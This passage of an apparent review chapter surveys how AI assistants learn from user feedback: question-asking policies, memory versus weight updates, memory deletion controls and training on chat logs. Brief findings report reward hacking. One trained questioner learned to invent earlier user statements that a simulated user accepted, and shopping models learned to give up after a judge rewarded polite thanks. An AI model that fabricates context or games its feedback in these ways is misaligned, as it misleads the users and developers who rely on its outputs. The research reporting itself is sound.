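People also differ in how much they mind interruptions, and assistants are poor at remembering these preferences. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) found that current memory systems helped assistants only slightly in choosing settings such as how often to contact a user unprompted. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder. All four memory systems examined had stored the objection, but only one showed it to the assistant when the assistant next had to decide whether to contact the user.

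## What should an interaction protocol for live feedback look like?

When the manager of the flats dislikes a draft, she can press a thumbs-down button, type a complaint or cut the text herself. An *interaction protocol* is the set of rules for who may give feedback and in what form, when the model asks questions, and what it does with the answers. A good protocol gets a lot of useful information from her with little effort on her part.

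### What each kind of feedback conveys

| Channel | Example | What the model learns | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Thumbs-down on a notice | The draft wasn't good enough, but not why | One click |
| Comparison | She picks the shorter of two notices | Which is better, though both may be bad | Reading two drafts |
| Free text | "Too long, people read these on the stairs" | The fault, and perhaps the reason | Finding the words |
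| Direct edit | She deletes the last paragraph | What a better draft looks like, but not the reason | Doing part of the work herself |
| Changed plan | She strikes "explain the cause" from an outline | What to do differently, before it has written anything | Reading the plan |
| Explicit criterion | "Notices never name a tenant" | A test it can apply to later drafts | Thinking of a general rule and its exceptions |
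| Answer to a question | "Yes, but only on the stairs" | The thing it was unsure about | An interruption and a short reply |

Ratings can be cheaper and easier to give than comparisons, according to *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026). Comparisons are easy to interpret but purely relative. If both notices name Mr Osei, the manager's choice between them won't show that she can use neither. A system can also collect both. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) describes a simple setting in which a mixture of the two produces more accurate scores than spending the same budget on either alone.

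People can judge more than two drafts at once. Shi notes in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) that the raters for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. Those 36 give less information than 36 separate judgments, because anyone who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C. Larger comparisons also take more effort. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts compared clips of simulated behaviour in pairs and in groups. Seven disliked how little control the pairs gave them, but one participant found pairs quick and "less cognitively demanding".

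How a system presents the drafts also affects how easily a person can compare them. Shi notes that two versions of a computer program are hard to compare because the person has to read and perhaps run both. Shi also describes a tool that splits two written answers into separate claims and links the corresponding ones, so that a rater can see where the answers differ.

People's behaviour may also reveal problems that they don't put into words. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) compared written feedback on websites with critiques inferred from watching people use them. With one model, revisions based on the inferred critiques added 365 lines of code, compared with 188 for written feedback. More code isn't necessarily better, but the two kinds of feedback also identified different faults. The inferred critiques focused on search, while the written feedback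 focused on filters and sorting.

### When should the model ask first?

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model's best guess is right with probability p. Acting on the guess is then worth p on average. If a question would settle the matter at a cost of c, asking first is worth 1 − c. The model should therefore ask when 1 − c is greater than p, or equivalently when

1 − p > c.

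If c is 0.1, a chatbot gets 0.9 by asking, so it should act without asking only when it is more than 90 per cent sure. For example, it should ask when it is 60 per cent sure, because acting would get it 0.6 on average, and act when it is 95 per cent sure, because acting would get it 0.95.

Whether the model should ask a question also depends on how serious a mistake would be, as does the scope of a correction. A fixed confidence threshold can't take this into account, and developers have to retune it for each task. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead had the model estimate how much the answer to a question would improve its decision, and subtract the burden on the user. This method matched or outperformed the best hand-tuned alternatives in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping.

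Easy corrections can reverse the result for the chatbot that is 60 per cent sure. If a wrong answer loses only 0.2 because the user can fix it, acting loses 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 on average. That is less than the 0.1 lost by asking a question, so the chatbot should now act and let the user correct any mistake.

In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' version of the assistance game, the assistant can ask a question first or act now and be corrected later. To evaluate a question, it simulates the replies a user might give, estimates how good its answer would be after each, and subtracts a penalty for the words both sides have to read or write. It evaluates acting now and being corrected later in the same way. When the simulated users could correct finished answers, this assistant asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, counting corrections, than the other methods they compared.

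In a second test, the assistant planned cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given other users' preferences as examples, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the hidden preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Without the examples, it satisfied about as many preferences as an assistant that always asked, but asked an eleventh as many questions. The method looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful mainly for suggesting a better question to ask next.

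A model that is unsure what someone wants doesn't always need to ask. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group choosing a flat. If the same flat is best however the group settles an open question about its preferences, the model can recommend it without asking. If each answer would make a different flat best, the model should ask. If no flat meets both the budget and the commuting time limit, learning more about the group's preferences won't help, so the model should propose relaxing one of the limits.

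GPT-6 Astra chose correctly between these courses of action in 93 per cent of 4,320 problems. Of its 321 mistakes, 303 came on problems where it could simply have acted. Claude 5 Sonnet made 551 mistakes, 468 of them on such problems. The instructions were part of the problem. In a related test with matched pairs of problems, Astra got 77 per cent of the pairs entirely right, and 98 per cent when the instructions spelled out what the response had to contain.

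These models intervened too often, whereas the reasoning models that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested asked questions too rarely. The difference may come from the prompts. Li and colleagues' prompt listed asking and relaxing among the possible responses, which could suggest to a model that something was missing. In ordinary question answering, the request pushes the model towards an answer. A model may err in different directions in different settings, so developers have to test it in the setting where people will use it.

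### Choosing the question

Once a model has decided to ask, it has to choose a question. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) proposed having the model interview its user, a method called *generative active task elicitation*, or GATE. In an older method called active learning, a program picks the most informative example from a fixed pool and asks a person to label it. In GATE, the model writes its own questions and the person can answer freely.

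The study had 388 participants. GPT-4 interviewed some of them for five minutes, asking them to judge invented borderline cases, answer yes-or-no questions, or answer open-ended ones. Others wrote a description of what they wanted or labelled examples. GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgments about which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a program should accept.

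Interviews led to better predictions than written descriptions in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the score also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three domains, although there were too few participants to confirm this for the moral questions. People generally found interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a description. A description can fail because people don't foresee the cases that will matter. For example, one participant wrote that an email address "should finish with .com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in .edu.

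Li and colleagues simply told GPT-4 to ask informative questions. More recent systems calculate which question is the most informative, a method called *adaptive questioning*. They measure uncertainty as entropy,

H = −Σ P log₂ P,

where the sum runs over the possibilities. An even choice between two options has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has 0. The best question is the one with the largest *expected information gain*, which is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer.

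Suppose half of all users want short notices, half want a friendly tone, and half want dates in bold. Tone and length are correlated. Of the people who want a friendly tone, 80 per cent also want short notices, and of those who want a formal tone, 80 per cent want long ones. Bold dates are unrelated to either. Asking about bold dates removes 1 bit of uncertainty. Asking about tone also removes 1 bit, and it makes the chatbot 80 per cent sure about length, which reduces the uncertainty about length from 1 bit to 0.72. The total gain is 1.28 bits, so the chatbot should ask about tone first.

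*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li et al., 2026) applies this to a *cold start*, in which the system knows nothing about a new user. Its method, CAPE, learns which preferences go together from complete profiles of other users. It then asks a new user five questions and predicts the rest of the profile. In one example, two simulated users ask why somebody might walk to work. CAPE asks both whether they like a conversational tone. One does, so it asks that user about humour. The other strongly dislikes it, so it asks about formal definitions instead. After five questions, CAPE has found all three preferences for each user. A model trained by reinforcement learning asks both users the same five questions and finds one of the first user's preferences and none of the second's.

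Bose and colleagues scored replies on a scale where 0 is a generic reply and 100 is one written with the user's full profile. Averaged over four subjects, CAPE scored 80.8 and the trained model 68.5. Replies written for the average user, without asking any questions, scored about 75.5. CAPE's five questions therefore added only about five points, and the trained model scored lower than this no-question baseline. Five adaptively chosen questions worked as well as six random ones, so choosing them adaptively saved only one question. Most of CAPE's success came from using general patterns in what people want and which preferences go together.

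All the users were simulated, and simulated users can reward odd behaviour. When Bose and colleagues made their simulated users more talkative, the trained model learned to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulator responded as if these were real.

The order and number of questions matter too. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a model to ask general questions before specific ones. They deleted details from film viewers' profiles one at a time, starting with the most specific, such as favourite directors, and the model learned to ask the question that would restore each missing detail. In use, it therefore asks about genres first and directors later. In *VISTA* (2026), the system ends the interview once the best remaining question is expected to yield less than a set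 fraction of the information expected from the best first question.

Some evidence suggests that a model can learn to ask better questions. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, started with very detailed descriptions of photographs, hid some of the details, and had a small model question a simulated user who knew them. They rewarded the model for the share of hidden details it recovered. Training raised this share from 28 to 78 per cent with the same number of questions. When neither model could ask questions, the trained model did no better than the original, so the improvement didn't come just from better guessing.

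The researchers then had 76 people describe target images and answer questions from each version of the model, stopping whenever they liked.

| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Improvement in the description's similarity to the reference | 0.018 | 0.035 |

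People got better results in less time and with fewer interruptions, but they read and wrote more. So the trained model is less of a burden only for users who mind interruptions more than long questions. The participants also had the target picture in front of them, but the manager may not know what she wants until she has seen a draft, and questions asked before then can't reveal it.

The study provides less evidence about when a model should stop, because the participants decided that. With simulated users, the trained models asked too few questions when they could choose how many to ask, and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when they had to ask one question for each hidden detail.

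### Thirty people and six hundred tasks

Questions are only one channel. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, gave 30 people four channels at once and tested whether an AI agent could learn from them over 20 tasks. Half were doctoral students in computer science, who had the agent write abstracts for research papers. The other half had experience of data analysis and had it make charts. A session went like this:

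1. The agent showed a plan and a draft list of criteria for a good result. The person could change either.
2. The agent produced a draft, and an automatic checker marked it pass or fail on each criterion. The person could overrule the marks.
3. The person sent messages or edited the draft directly, for instance by dragging parts of a chart to a new position.
4. The checker revised the criteria to reflect what the person had done, and the agent revised the draft. This continued until the person was satisfied.

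For ten people, the agent adapted through its context. After each session, a language model turned the person's actions into notes about preferences and procedures. For another ten, the agent adapted through its weights, by training to prefer the final version of each piece of work to the first. The last ten worked with an agent that didn't adapt.

Wang and colleagues judged the adapted agents by their first draft for each new task, before the person had helped with it. The table shows the percentage of the task's final criteria that this draft met. For comparison, it gives the scores of an agent that had learned nothing and of the version the person finished with.

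| | Unadapted first draft | Adapted first draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts, adapted through context | 81.7 | 85.4 | 89.5 |
| Charts, adapted through context | 77.0 | 86.9 | 95.0 |
| Abstracts, adapted through weights | 82.8 | 86.5 | 91.1 |
| Charts, adapted through weights | 69.0 | 81.1 | 93.8 |

In every row, the adapted agent scored about halfway between the unadapted draft and the finished work. The study's summary gives relative gains of 4.5 to 12.9 per cent for context and 4.5 to 20.9 per cent for weights, although the scores in the last row imply a largest gain of 17.5 per cent rather than 20.9. On 30 further tasks done without help, the adapted agents gained 2.2 to 5.0 points. The rows for context and weights come from different people, so they don't show which method is better.

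The gains may be somewhat inflated. People settled on the final criteria in sessions that began with the adapted agent's draft, so the criteria may fit that draft better than one they never saw. Each row also includes only five people. The significance tests compared 100 tasks in each row, but 20 tasks from one person are weaker evidence than 20 from different people.

The extra channels clearly helped. Using data from the people whose agent hadn't adapted, Wang and colleagues compared notes based on everything a person did with notes based on messages alone. For charts, notes from messages raised the score from 66.4 to 68.0, while notes from all actions raised it to 75.6. For abstracts, the score rose from 80.8 to 81.9 with messages and to 84.9 with all actions. A system that reads only users' messages would have missed most of the benefit. The comparison doesn't show how much each of the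 other channels contributed.

The evolving lists of criteria, or *rubrics*, also revealed faults that a language model missed when it wrote the criteria from the instructions alone. Unaided first drafts of abstracts scored 98.3 per cent on the model's criteria but 82.3 per cent on the evolved ones. For charts, the scores were 88.7 and 66.4 per cent. Finished work scored well on the evolved criteria, so they weren't failing everything. They revealed many more faults in charts than criteria that people wrote unaided, but about the same number in abstracts, so the doctoral students could apparently describe a good abstract without help.

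The agents picked up over 70 per cent of what people taught them about terminology and surface rules such as word limits, but only 42 to 43 per cent of the lessons about how to frame the problem and how specific to be. Unlike a word limit, which applies to every abstract, the right framing depends on the paper.

Each person's agent also got better at things that other people wanted. Wang and colleagues called a criterion shared if it appeared in more than 60 per cent of the other users' rubrics for the same task, and about 69 per cent of criteria were shared. The adapted agents' success rose by 0.3 to 8.8 per cent on shared criteria and by 6.2 to 19.6 per cent on personal ones. But the gains on shared criteria are gains on standards that people have in common, and the researchers didn't test whether one person's agent would help another person.

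They tried to combine what several people had taught. Merging the notes into a single set raised overall success by 1.1 per cent on charts but lowered it by 2.7 per cent on abstracts. Training one model on everybody's data had a similar effect, raising success by 3.3 per cent on charts and lowering it by 2.3 per cent on abstracts. Averaging the separately trained weights worked better, with gains of 3.1 per cent on charts and 1.0 per cent on abstracts. On abstracts, merging the notes or pooling the data hurt performance even on the shared criteria, so combining feedback from several good teachers doesn't automatically produce a better agent.

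### A complete protocol

These parts fit together into a protocol with seven steps. Suppose the manager needs a notice about an inspection of the lift.

1. **Propose.** The chatbot is fairly sure what she wants, and she can fix a bad draft quickly, so it doesn't ask anything. It writes two sentences and mentions that it assumed the notice was for the stairs.
2. **Receive feedback.** She deletes "Please make alternative arrangements". In its place she types that anyone who can't manage the stairs should ring Dana, the caretaker, and adds the number.
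3. **Restate the lesson and its scope.** The edit doesn't reveal whether Dana's number belongs on every notice. The chatbot says that it will add the number whenever the lift is out of use, and leave other notices as they are.
4. **Confirm.** The manager agrees, but only until Dana retires at the end of March.
5. **Apply.** In February, the lift breaks down. The chatbot's first draft includes Dana's number, while its notice about the bins doesn't.
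6. **Record who taught it.** The stored note contains the lesson, its scope, its end date, the manager's name and the edit it came from. If Dana later asks the chatbot to leave her number off, the note shows that this would overrule the manager. Whether Dana may do so is a question about authority that the record can't answer.
7. **Allow undo.** Dana retires early. The manager deletes the note, and the chatbot lists the notices that used it, so she can take down the one still on the stairs.

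The steps for confirming and recording have the least evidence. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that interviews investors. The system compares several kinds of question by expected information gain, and may ask the investor to choose between two portfolios or to confirm a general rule. It stores each confirmed rule with a measure of confidence and a label for whether the rule is absolute or flexible. It also keeps an unalterable log of every response. The system made better early recommendations than the alternatives, but the researchers tested it only on simulated investors and didn't measure how much the log or the confirmations contributed.

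*CAPTURE* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for confirming. It considers an agent that notices an apparent change in a user's preferences, which could be genuine or the result of someone tampering with the agent's memory. If answers are accurate enough and take little enough effort to get, an agent that can ask will make better decisions than any agent that must accept or reject the change immediately. The paper notes that this argument isn't evidence of how accurate people's answers are. A busy manager, for example, might well approve a restated lesson without reading it.

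| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Partly tested | Wang and colleagues showed people a plan but didn't measure its separate effect; only simulated users have tested the rule for asking or acting |
| Receive feedback | Tested with people | Using all actions worked better than using messages alone |
| Restate the lesson and its scope | Partly tested | People could correct the criteria that the checker inferred, but these didn't say which later tasks they covered |
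| Confirm | Proposal | Theory, and a system with simulated users |
| Apply | Tested with people | First drafts improved on later tasks |
| Record who taught it | Proposal | GUIDE logs responses, but from one user at a time |
| Allow undo | Proposal | People could edit the agent's notes, but nobody measured whether deleting one removed its effects |

None of these studies tested the whole sequence, and running all seven steps after every remark would be tiresome. The chatbot can use the same rule to decide when to confirm a lesson as it uses to decide when to ask a question. It can usually skip confirmation for notices that the manager reads before they go up, but it should confirm a doubtful lesson before emailing tenants directly.

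## Should a lesson stay in the conversation, go into memory or change the weights?

The manager could remove Dana's number from future notices by deleting one note, so a phone number belongs in memory rather than in the weights. The choice is harder for a lesson that takes dozens of conversations to teach, or one that would help everyone who uses the model.

### What users can see and delete

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page from October 2026, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. The newer of its two memory systems keeps updating a summary of information about the user. The user can read and correct this summary, but it leaves out some of the information that ChatGPT can use. ChatGPT sometimes lists its sources below a reply, but this list can also be incomplete.

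Deleting something from ChatGPT can take several steps. If ChatGPT saved Dana's number from a chat, the manager has to delete both the saved memory and the chat, then remove the number from the summary and any files or connected apps that contain it. If she deletes only the chat, the saved memory can remain. An option called "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but leaves the original in place. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

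Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves its memory as separate topics, which users can open, edit or delete one at a time. They can also pause memory or erase all of it. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive topics such as health, religion and politics, and it never stores immigration status or criminal history, even on request. Deleting a chat doesn't delete the memories that came from it. Memories also remain if an employer turns memory off for the whole organisation, and employees can't see or delete them in their settings until the employer turns memory back on. Google's Gemini lets people switch personalisation off for a single chat, but Google warns that Gemini can still use what came earlier in that chat.

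Notes also go out of date. OpenAI says good memory should account for the passage of time, so that a birthday party planned for next Saturday isn't still listed as upcoming after it has happened. The manager's note about Dana had an end date for the same reason.

A remark can also end up in the weights. On personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models unless the user opts out. Deleting a chat doesn't change the weights of a model that has already been trained on it.

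### Fourteen ways to adapt

The 30-person study of abstracts and charts couldn't show whether context or weights worked better, because different people tested each. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on the same tasks. An agent built on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion weights, was given 109 tasks in four settings: fixing bugs in a Python library, using a suite of apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and repairing queries to a financial database. Tasks from the same setting came one after another, so the agent could use what it had learned earlier.

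The agent made 16 attempts at each task, and the researchers scored these before it could learn from them. It then learned from those attempts and from one or two further rounds before moving on. To learn, it could keep complete records of earlier attempts in its context, up to 75,776 tokens. It could also train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed.

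The researchers tried four rules for keeping records, which differed in whether they favoured old or new attempts and whether they included failed ones. They also tried two ways of training the adapter. Reinforcement learning made the agent more likely to repeat attempts that scored above the average of their round. In *self-distillation*, a copy of the model was also given a successful attempt or a report of what had gone wrong, and the agent learned to match the copy's word choices. The researchers used each rule and each training method alone, then combined them in all eight possible pairs, for a total of 14 ways of adapting.

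The table gives the average success rate across the four settings. The right-hand column uses the rule that did best on its own, which kept the earliest successful attempts.

| | Without records | With records |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed | 28.8% | 49.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 51.6% |
| Self-distillation | 27.1% | 48.2% |

The best combination of records and reinforcement learning gained 22.8 points, and records alone account for 20.6 of them. The other 2.2 points are uncertain because more than half of that difference came from one of the five task orders on which the researchers ran every method. But reinforcement learning probably does help, since it raised the average under all four record-keeping rules, by 1.1 to 6.3 points.

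Complete records fill the context quickly. On the bug-fixing tasks, a rule that kept the earliest attempts, including failures, ran out of room at about the fourth of 22 tasks. The success rate over the whole series was still 36 per cent, compared with 13 per cent without records. Apparently, a few worked examples were enough to teach the agent to navigate the library. The database series, which was twice as long as the others, was the only one where reinforcement learning alone did as well as the best records, at about 33 per cent each.

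With the records, the agent spent less time looking up things it already knew, but it also did less checking. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted an answer without running any queries. In one of the app tasks, it had to split a $119 electricity bill between four people. It asked each flatmate for $31.25 and stopped there. That is a quarter of $125, so the agent may have copied the figure from an earlier bill. When it was also trained with reinforcement learning, it worked out the correct share of $29.75 and read its payment requests back before finishing. It passed this task on 10 of 16 attempts with records alone and on all 16 with both.

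Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that the records make the agent more likely to repeat shortcuts from earlier tasks, and that reinforcement learning can correct this because the reward depends on solving the current task. They didn't test whether the extra checks caused the extra successes, and checking doesn't always help. On one database task, agents that ran a query first failed just as often as the agent that didn't, because the grader required the rows in an order that wasn't in the instructions.

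All the feedback in this study came from the environments rather than from people, for example as the number of software tests that a bug fix passed. The agent also had at least 32 graded attempts at every task, whereas the manager isn't going to grade 32 versions of a notice. The study is good evidence about what an agent can learn from plentiful, accurate feedback, but much weaker evidence about what it can learn from a few complaints.

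Combining records and training also makes lessons harder to remove, because deleting the agent's records would leave part of what it had learned in place. The researchers retested one agent that had learned both ways, using bug-fixing tasks it had already seen. It succeeded on 44 per cent of attempts, 32 per cent after they removed its records, and 24 per cent after they removed its adapter.

### Polite customers and nightly training

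Most conversations don't come with software tests, so a system that trains on them has to decide which of its attempts went well. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied this decision with small Qwen3 models that could run on a phone or laptop. Its 127 simulated runs lasted up to a year, and most took place in a simulated online shop. Each day, a model with 0.6 billion weights attempted 30 shopping tasks. A *judge* then chose the attempts worth learning from, and overnight training adjusted the model's adapter to make similar behaviour more likely.

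The first experiment compared several judges over 14 days. The exam had 50 tasks that the model never trained on, and a score of 100 would mean a perfect purchase every time. The untrained model scored about 13.

| What decided whether an attempt became a lesson | Average exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The simulated user's verdict, interpreted without error | 42 |
| The model's own judgment | 27 |
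| The model's own judgment after hearing from the user | 23 |
| Nothing (no training) | 14 |

The user never approved a failed attempt, but approved at most seven attempts in a whole run. Three of the five runs that relied on the user's verdict still came close to the ones that used the true outcome. Models that judged their own work improved for a week and then got worse. In the year-long runs, models that judged themselves after hearing from the user ended with an average score of 5. The comparison isn't quite even, because models in every run except those using the true outcome also got a second try at tasks they seemed to have failed.

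Kongsilp then used a separate model with fixed weights as a judge to interpret the user's reactions, so the learning model couldn't influence its own grades. This worked fairly well with simulated shoppers who reacted plainly. In the next experiment, with a revised judge, the shoppers behaved more like people, and some were polite about failures. One wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The model bought nothing. The shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, and the judge gave the attempt its top score.

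Three of the five runs trained on one to three such attempts on the first night. Their exam scores fell to 3 or less the next day and never recovered. In this shop, a model mostly learns to complete a purchase. The untrained model bought something on 19 per cent of exam tasks, and models that trained on true successes did so on 99 per cent. The collapsed models had learned to leave the shop without buying anything, and made a purchase on only 4 per cent of tasks.

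A third version of the judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and ignored silence, sarcasm and thanks for trying. On recorded reactions, it classed 1 per cent of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 16 per cent for the previous version. That test slightly favours the new judge, because the instructions used to train it contained an example almost identical to the loafers case. Four of the five new runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, and the other collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night.

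By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. They learned from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for runs that used the true outcome. Having so few attempts to learn from is one possible cause of the decline, but Kongsilp didn't test it.

A judge can't learn from a user's reactions what the user doesn't know, however well it interprets them. In a customer-service test, the model had to change bookings and orders in a database that the simulated customers couldn't see. One customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights. The model didn't complete the task, but the customer said everything was perfect. The judge interpreted such thanks correctly, yet 80 per cent of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks that a model with 1.7 billion weights completed fell from 23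 per cent to 4 per cent.

Training on the true outcome also lowered that model's score, from 23 to 13 per cent. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4 and 13 per cent could be chance. The lessons in the true-outcome runs were all correct, but nearly three quarters of them came from airline tasks, which the model found easiest. Its success rate rose from 28 to 35 per cent on airline tasks but fell from 32 to 10 per cent on phone support, which it never practised.

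Across 97 of the two-week runs in the shop, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (the rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share always went with a lower score). Kongsilp acknowledges that this is partly circular, because a model that has stopped buying things has mostly failures to learn from. The first night is better evidence because all the runs began at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a separate judge, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of these ended with a score of 3 or below. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it had never learned from anything.

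A system could also misread a thank-you and save a bad note to memory, but a person could find that note and delete it. The run that collapsed under the third judge stayed at zero for all 60 days. If someone had noticed the collapse, restoring the adapter from before the first night would presumably have fixed it.

Failures can be useful as text if the text includes the bad result. When the agent in the study by Mirtaheri and colleagues kept its newest records, adding failures and their test results to memory raised its success on bug fixing from 35 to 39 per cent but lowered its success on the app tasks from 78 to 67 per cent. The shopping models fared much worse because their training presented failures as successes.

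### Turning conversations into training data

Chatbot developers have a great many conversations to learn from, and many contain corrections. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) sorted the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5 per cent of the messages, the user tried again and gave feedback, while only 1.25 per cent contained praise. After the fifth turn, the share of messages in which the user tried again with feedback was 83 per cent.

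The researchers turned this feedback into training data as follows:

1. GPT-4o finds a message in which the user objects to a reply or refines the request, such as "Could you provide more details?"
2. An eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model rewrites the reply to take account of the message.
3. A reward model scores both versions, using a description of the user based on past conversations. The researchers discard the pair if the rewrite scores lower, and also filter out pairs of poor overall quality.
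4. Training adjusts Llama's weights to make the rewrite more likely than the original, given the conversation and the description of the user.

Ten people compared replies from the resulting model and the original Llama, and preferred the resulting model's 72.6 per cent of the time. A second method, which didn't use complaints directly, did about as well, at 74.0 per cent. Llama wrote 64 replies to a request, and the reward model picked the best and worst for that user.

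The complaints explain only part of the improvement. An automatic judge compared the models' replies with ChatGPT's original ones. The untrained Llama won 32.5 per cent of the comparisons, and the model trained with complaints won 52.0 per cent. When Jin and colleagues had Llama write new replies without seeing the old reply or the complaint, the trained model still won 46.3 per cent, so about 70 per cent of the gain did not require the user's feedback. The complaints may also have fitted Llama's replies badly, because users had made them about the ChatGPT replies that the researchers replaced.

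Without filtering, the gain on this kind of test was 2.5 points instead of 23.4. But the filter may also discard good corrections, because a reward model can favour a polished reply that leaves the user's problem unfixed, as happened with a similar judge in the earlier study of planted errors. The researchers count feedback that goes against common expectations as noise, which could include the unusual tastes that personalisation should serve. Training on conversations from 1,268 people worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten.

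Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's next message without asking for a rewrite. They compare how likely the model was to write each word of its original reply with how likely it would have been if it had already seen that message. Each word gets the score

A = log [P(word | conversation, next message) / P(word | conversation)],

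where both probabilities also depend on the words before it in the reply. Suppose the chatbot begins an email to the manager's insurer with "Hey", and she asks it to be more formal. If the probability of "Hey" was 0.2 and would have been 0.02 with her request in view, the score is log 0.1 ≈ −2.3, and training makes "Hey" less likely in similar emails. If she asks "What is 27 × 4?" instead, the probabilities hardly change, so the scores are close to zero and the model learns almost nothing.

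This is self-distillation, which slightly lowered the average when Mirtaheri and colleagues used it without records, but it did better here. The researchers trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations that others had selected because they contained feedback. An eight-billion-weight Qwen3 model improved on all five tests, though mostly by one to three points. A smaller version improved from 37.9 to 46.1 on a test of general helpfulness but lost 1.2 points on hard maths and coding questions. With randomly chosen conversations, the larger model gained less and lost 0.6 points on the hard maths and coding questions.

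The method can also adapt a model to one person. A simulated user preferred short, casual replies written for beginners, and after 50 exchanges a judge chose the trained model's replies over the original's more than 85 per cent of the time. After 200 exchanges, the figure was above 95 per cent, at least as high as for the original model with a full description of the user's preferences. When the researchers reversed those preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. A user can therefore reverse a preference stored in the weights by teaching the opposite, but this is slower than deleting a note from memory. The same model played the user and judged the replies, so real people may be harder to satisfy.

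Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish a well-meaning user from one who is steering the model towards unsafe behaviour. It would presumably also reinforce a failure if a customer sincerely thanked the model for it, because the method has no other evidence of what happened. Repeated lessons may also interfere with one another. *Sample-Efficient Parametric Learning from Natural Language* (2025) describes a simpler method, in which the model writes an answer with the feedback in view and then trains to write the same answer without it. With very little data, this could work better than leaving the feedback in the context. But in early tests, the model got worse at following earlier rules as feedback accumulated.

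### What belongs in the weights?

Developers can also train a model to be easier to teach, while each person's lessons stay in the context. Liang, Xia and colleagues tried this early on with robots in *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (2024). People told a robot what to do in ordinary language, Google's PaLM 2 model wrote code to control it, and the people corrected the result. The researchers trained the model on past teaching sessions to predict how a session would continue, including what the person would say next. The model could then simulate several continuations and choose the code that seemed likely to lead to success soonest, a kind of planning engineers call *model predictive control*.

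On 78 tasks with five types of robot, the average number of corrections fell from 2.4 to 1.9. Non-experts' success in teaching the model tasks it hadn't trained on rose by 26.9 per cent. The model also got better at learning new tasks on unfamiliar robots, so the training hadn't only taught it particular tasks. The later training on maths conversations with a teacher used the same strategy and helped Gemini 2.5 Flash use hints in other subjects.

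This division suits the manager's chatbot. If she says "too long" about one notice, the remark can stay in the conversation. Her rule about naming tenants belongs in memory, where she can read it, limit it to notices and delete it if she moves to another building. Almost everyone would benefit from a chatbot that shortens a draft when told it's too long, instead of only promising to be brief. Developers can train that habit into the weights and test it on many people's conversations before release.

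Her rules are unlikely to take up too much space as text. If each note takes 30 tokens, about 2,500 would fit into the space that Mirtaheri and colleagues allowed for records. But a model may ignore the notes, as the coding agents did with nearly half of one user's rules, or use them in the wrong place. A detailed memory can also encourage flattery. Training might work better for a preference that affects nearly every reply, such as plain language.

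Training also needn't impose one person's preferences on everybody. A developer can give each user a separate adapter, as Kongsilp did for each simulated run, and delete it if something goes wrong, but this deletes the good lessons along with the bad. The developer would also have to test the model to find out what else the training had changed. The fall in phone support, for example, showed up only because the exam included tasks the model had never practised.

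## Can a model work out a group's norms by taking part?

The manager of the flats told her chatbot that notices in her building don't name tenants. Suppose the residents add another chatbot to their group chat without telling it any rules, and it posts that water is leaking from Mr Osei's flat. Nobody answers for an hour, and then somebody writes, "Lovely, shall we put up his photo too?" A new resident who had posted this would realise they had broken a rule, and could probably guess which one.

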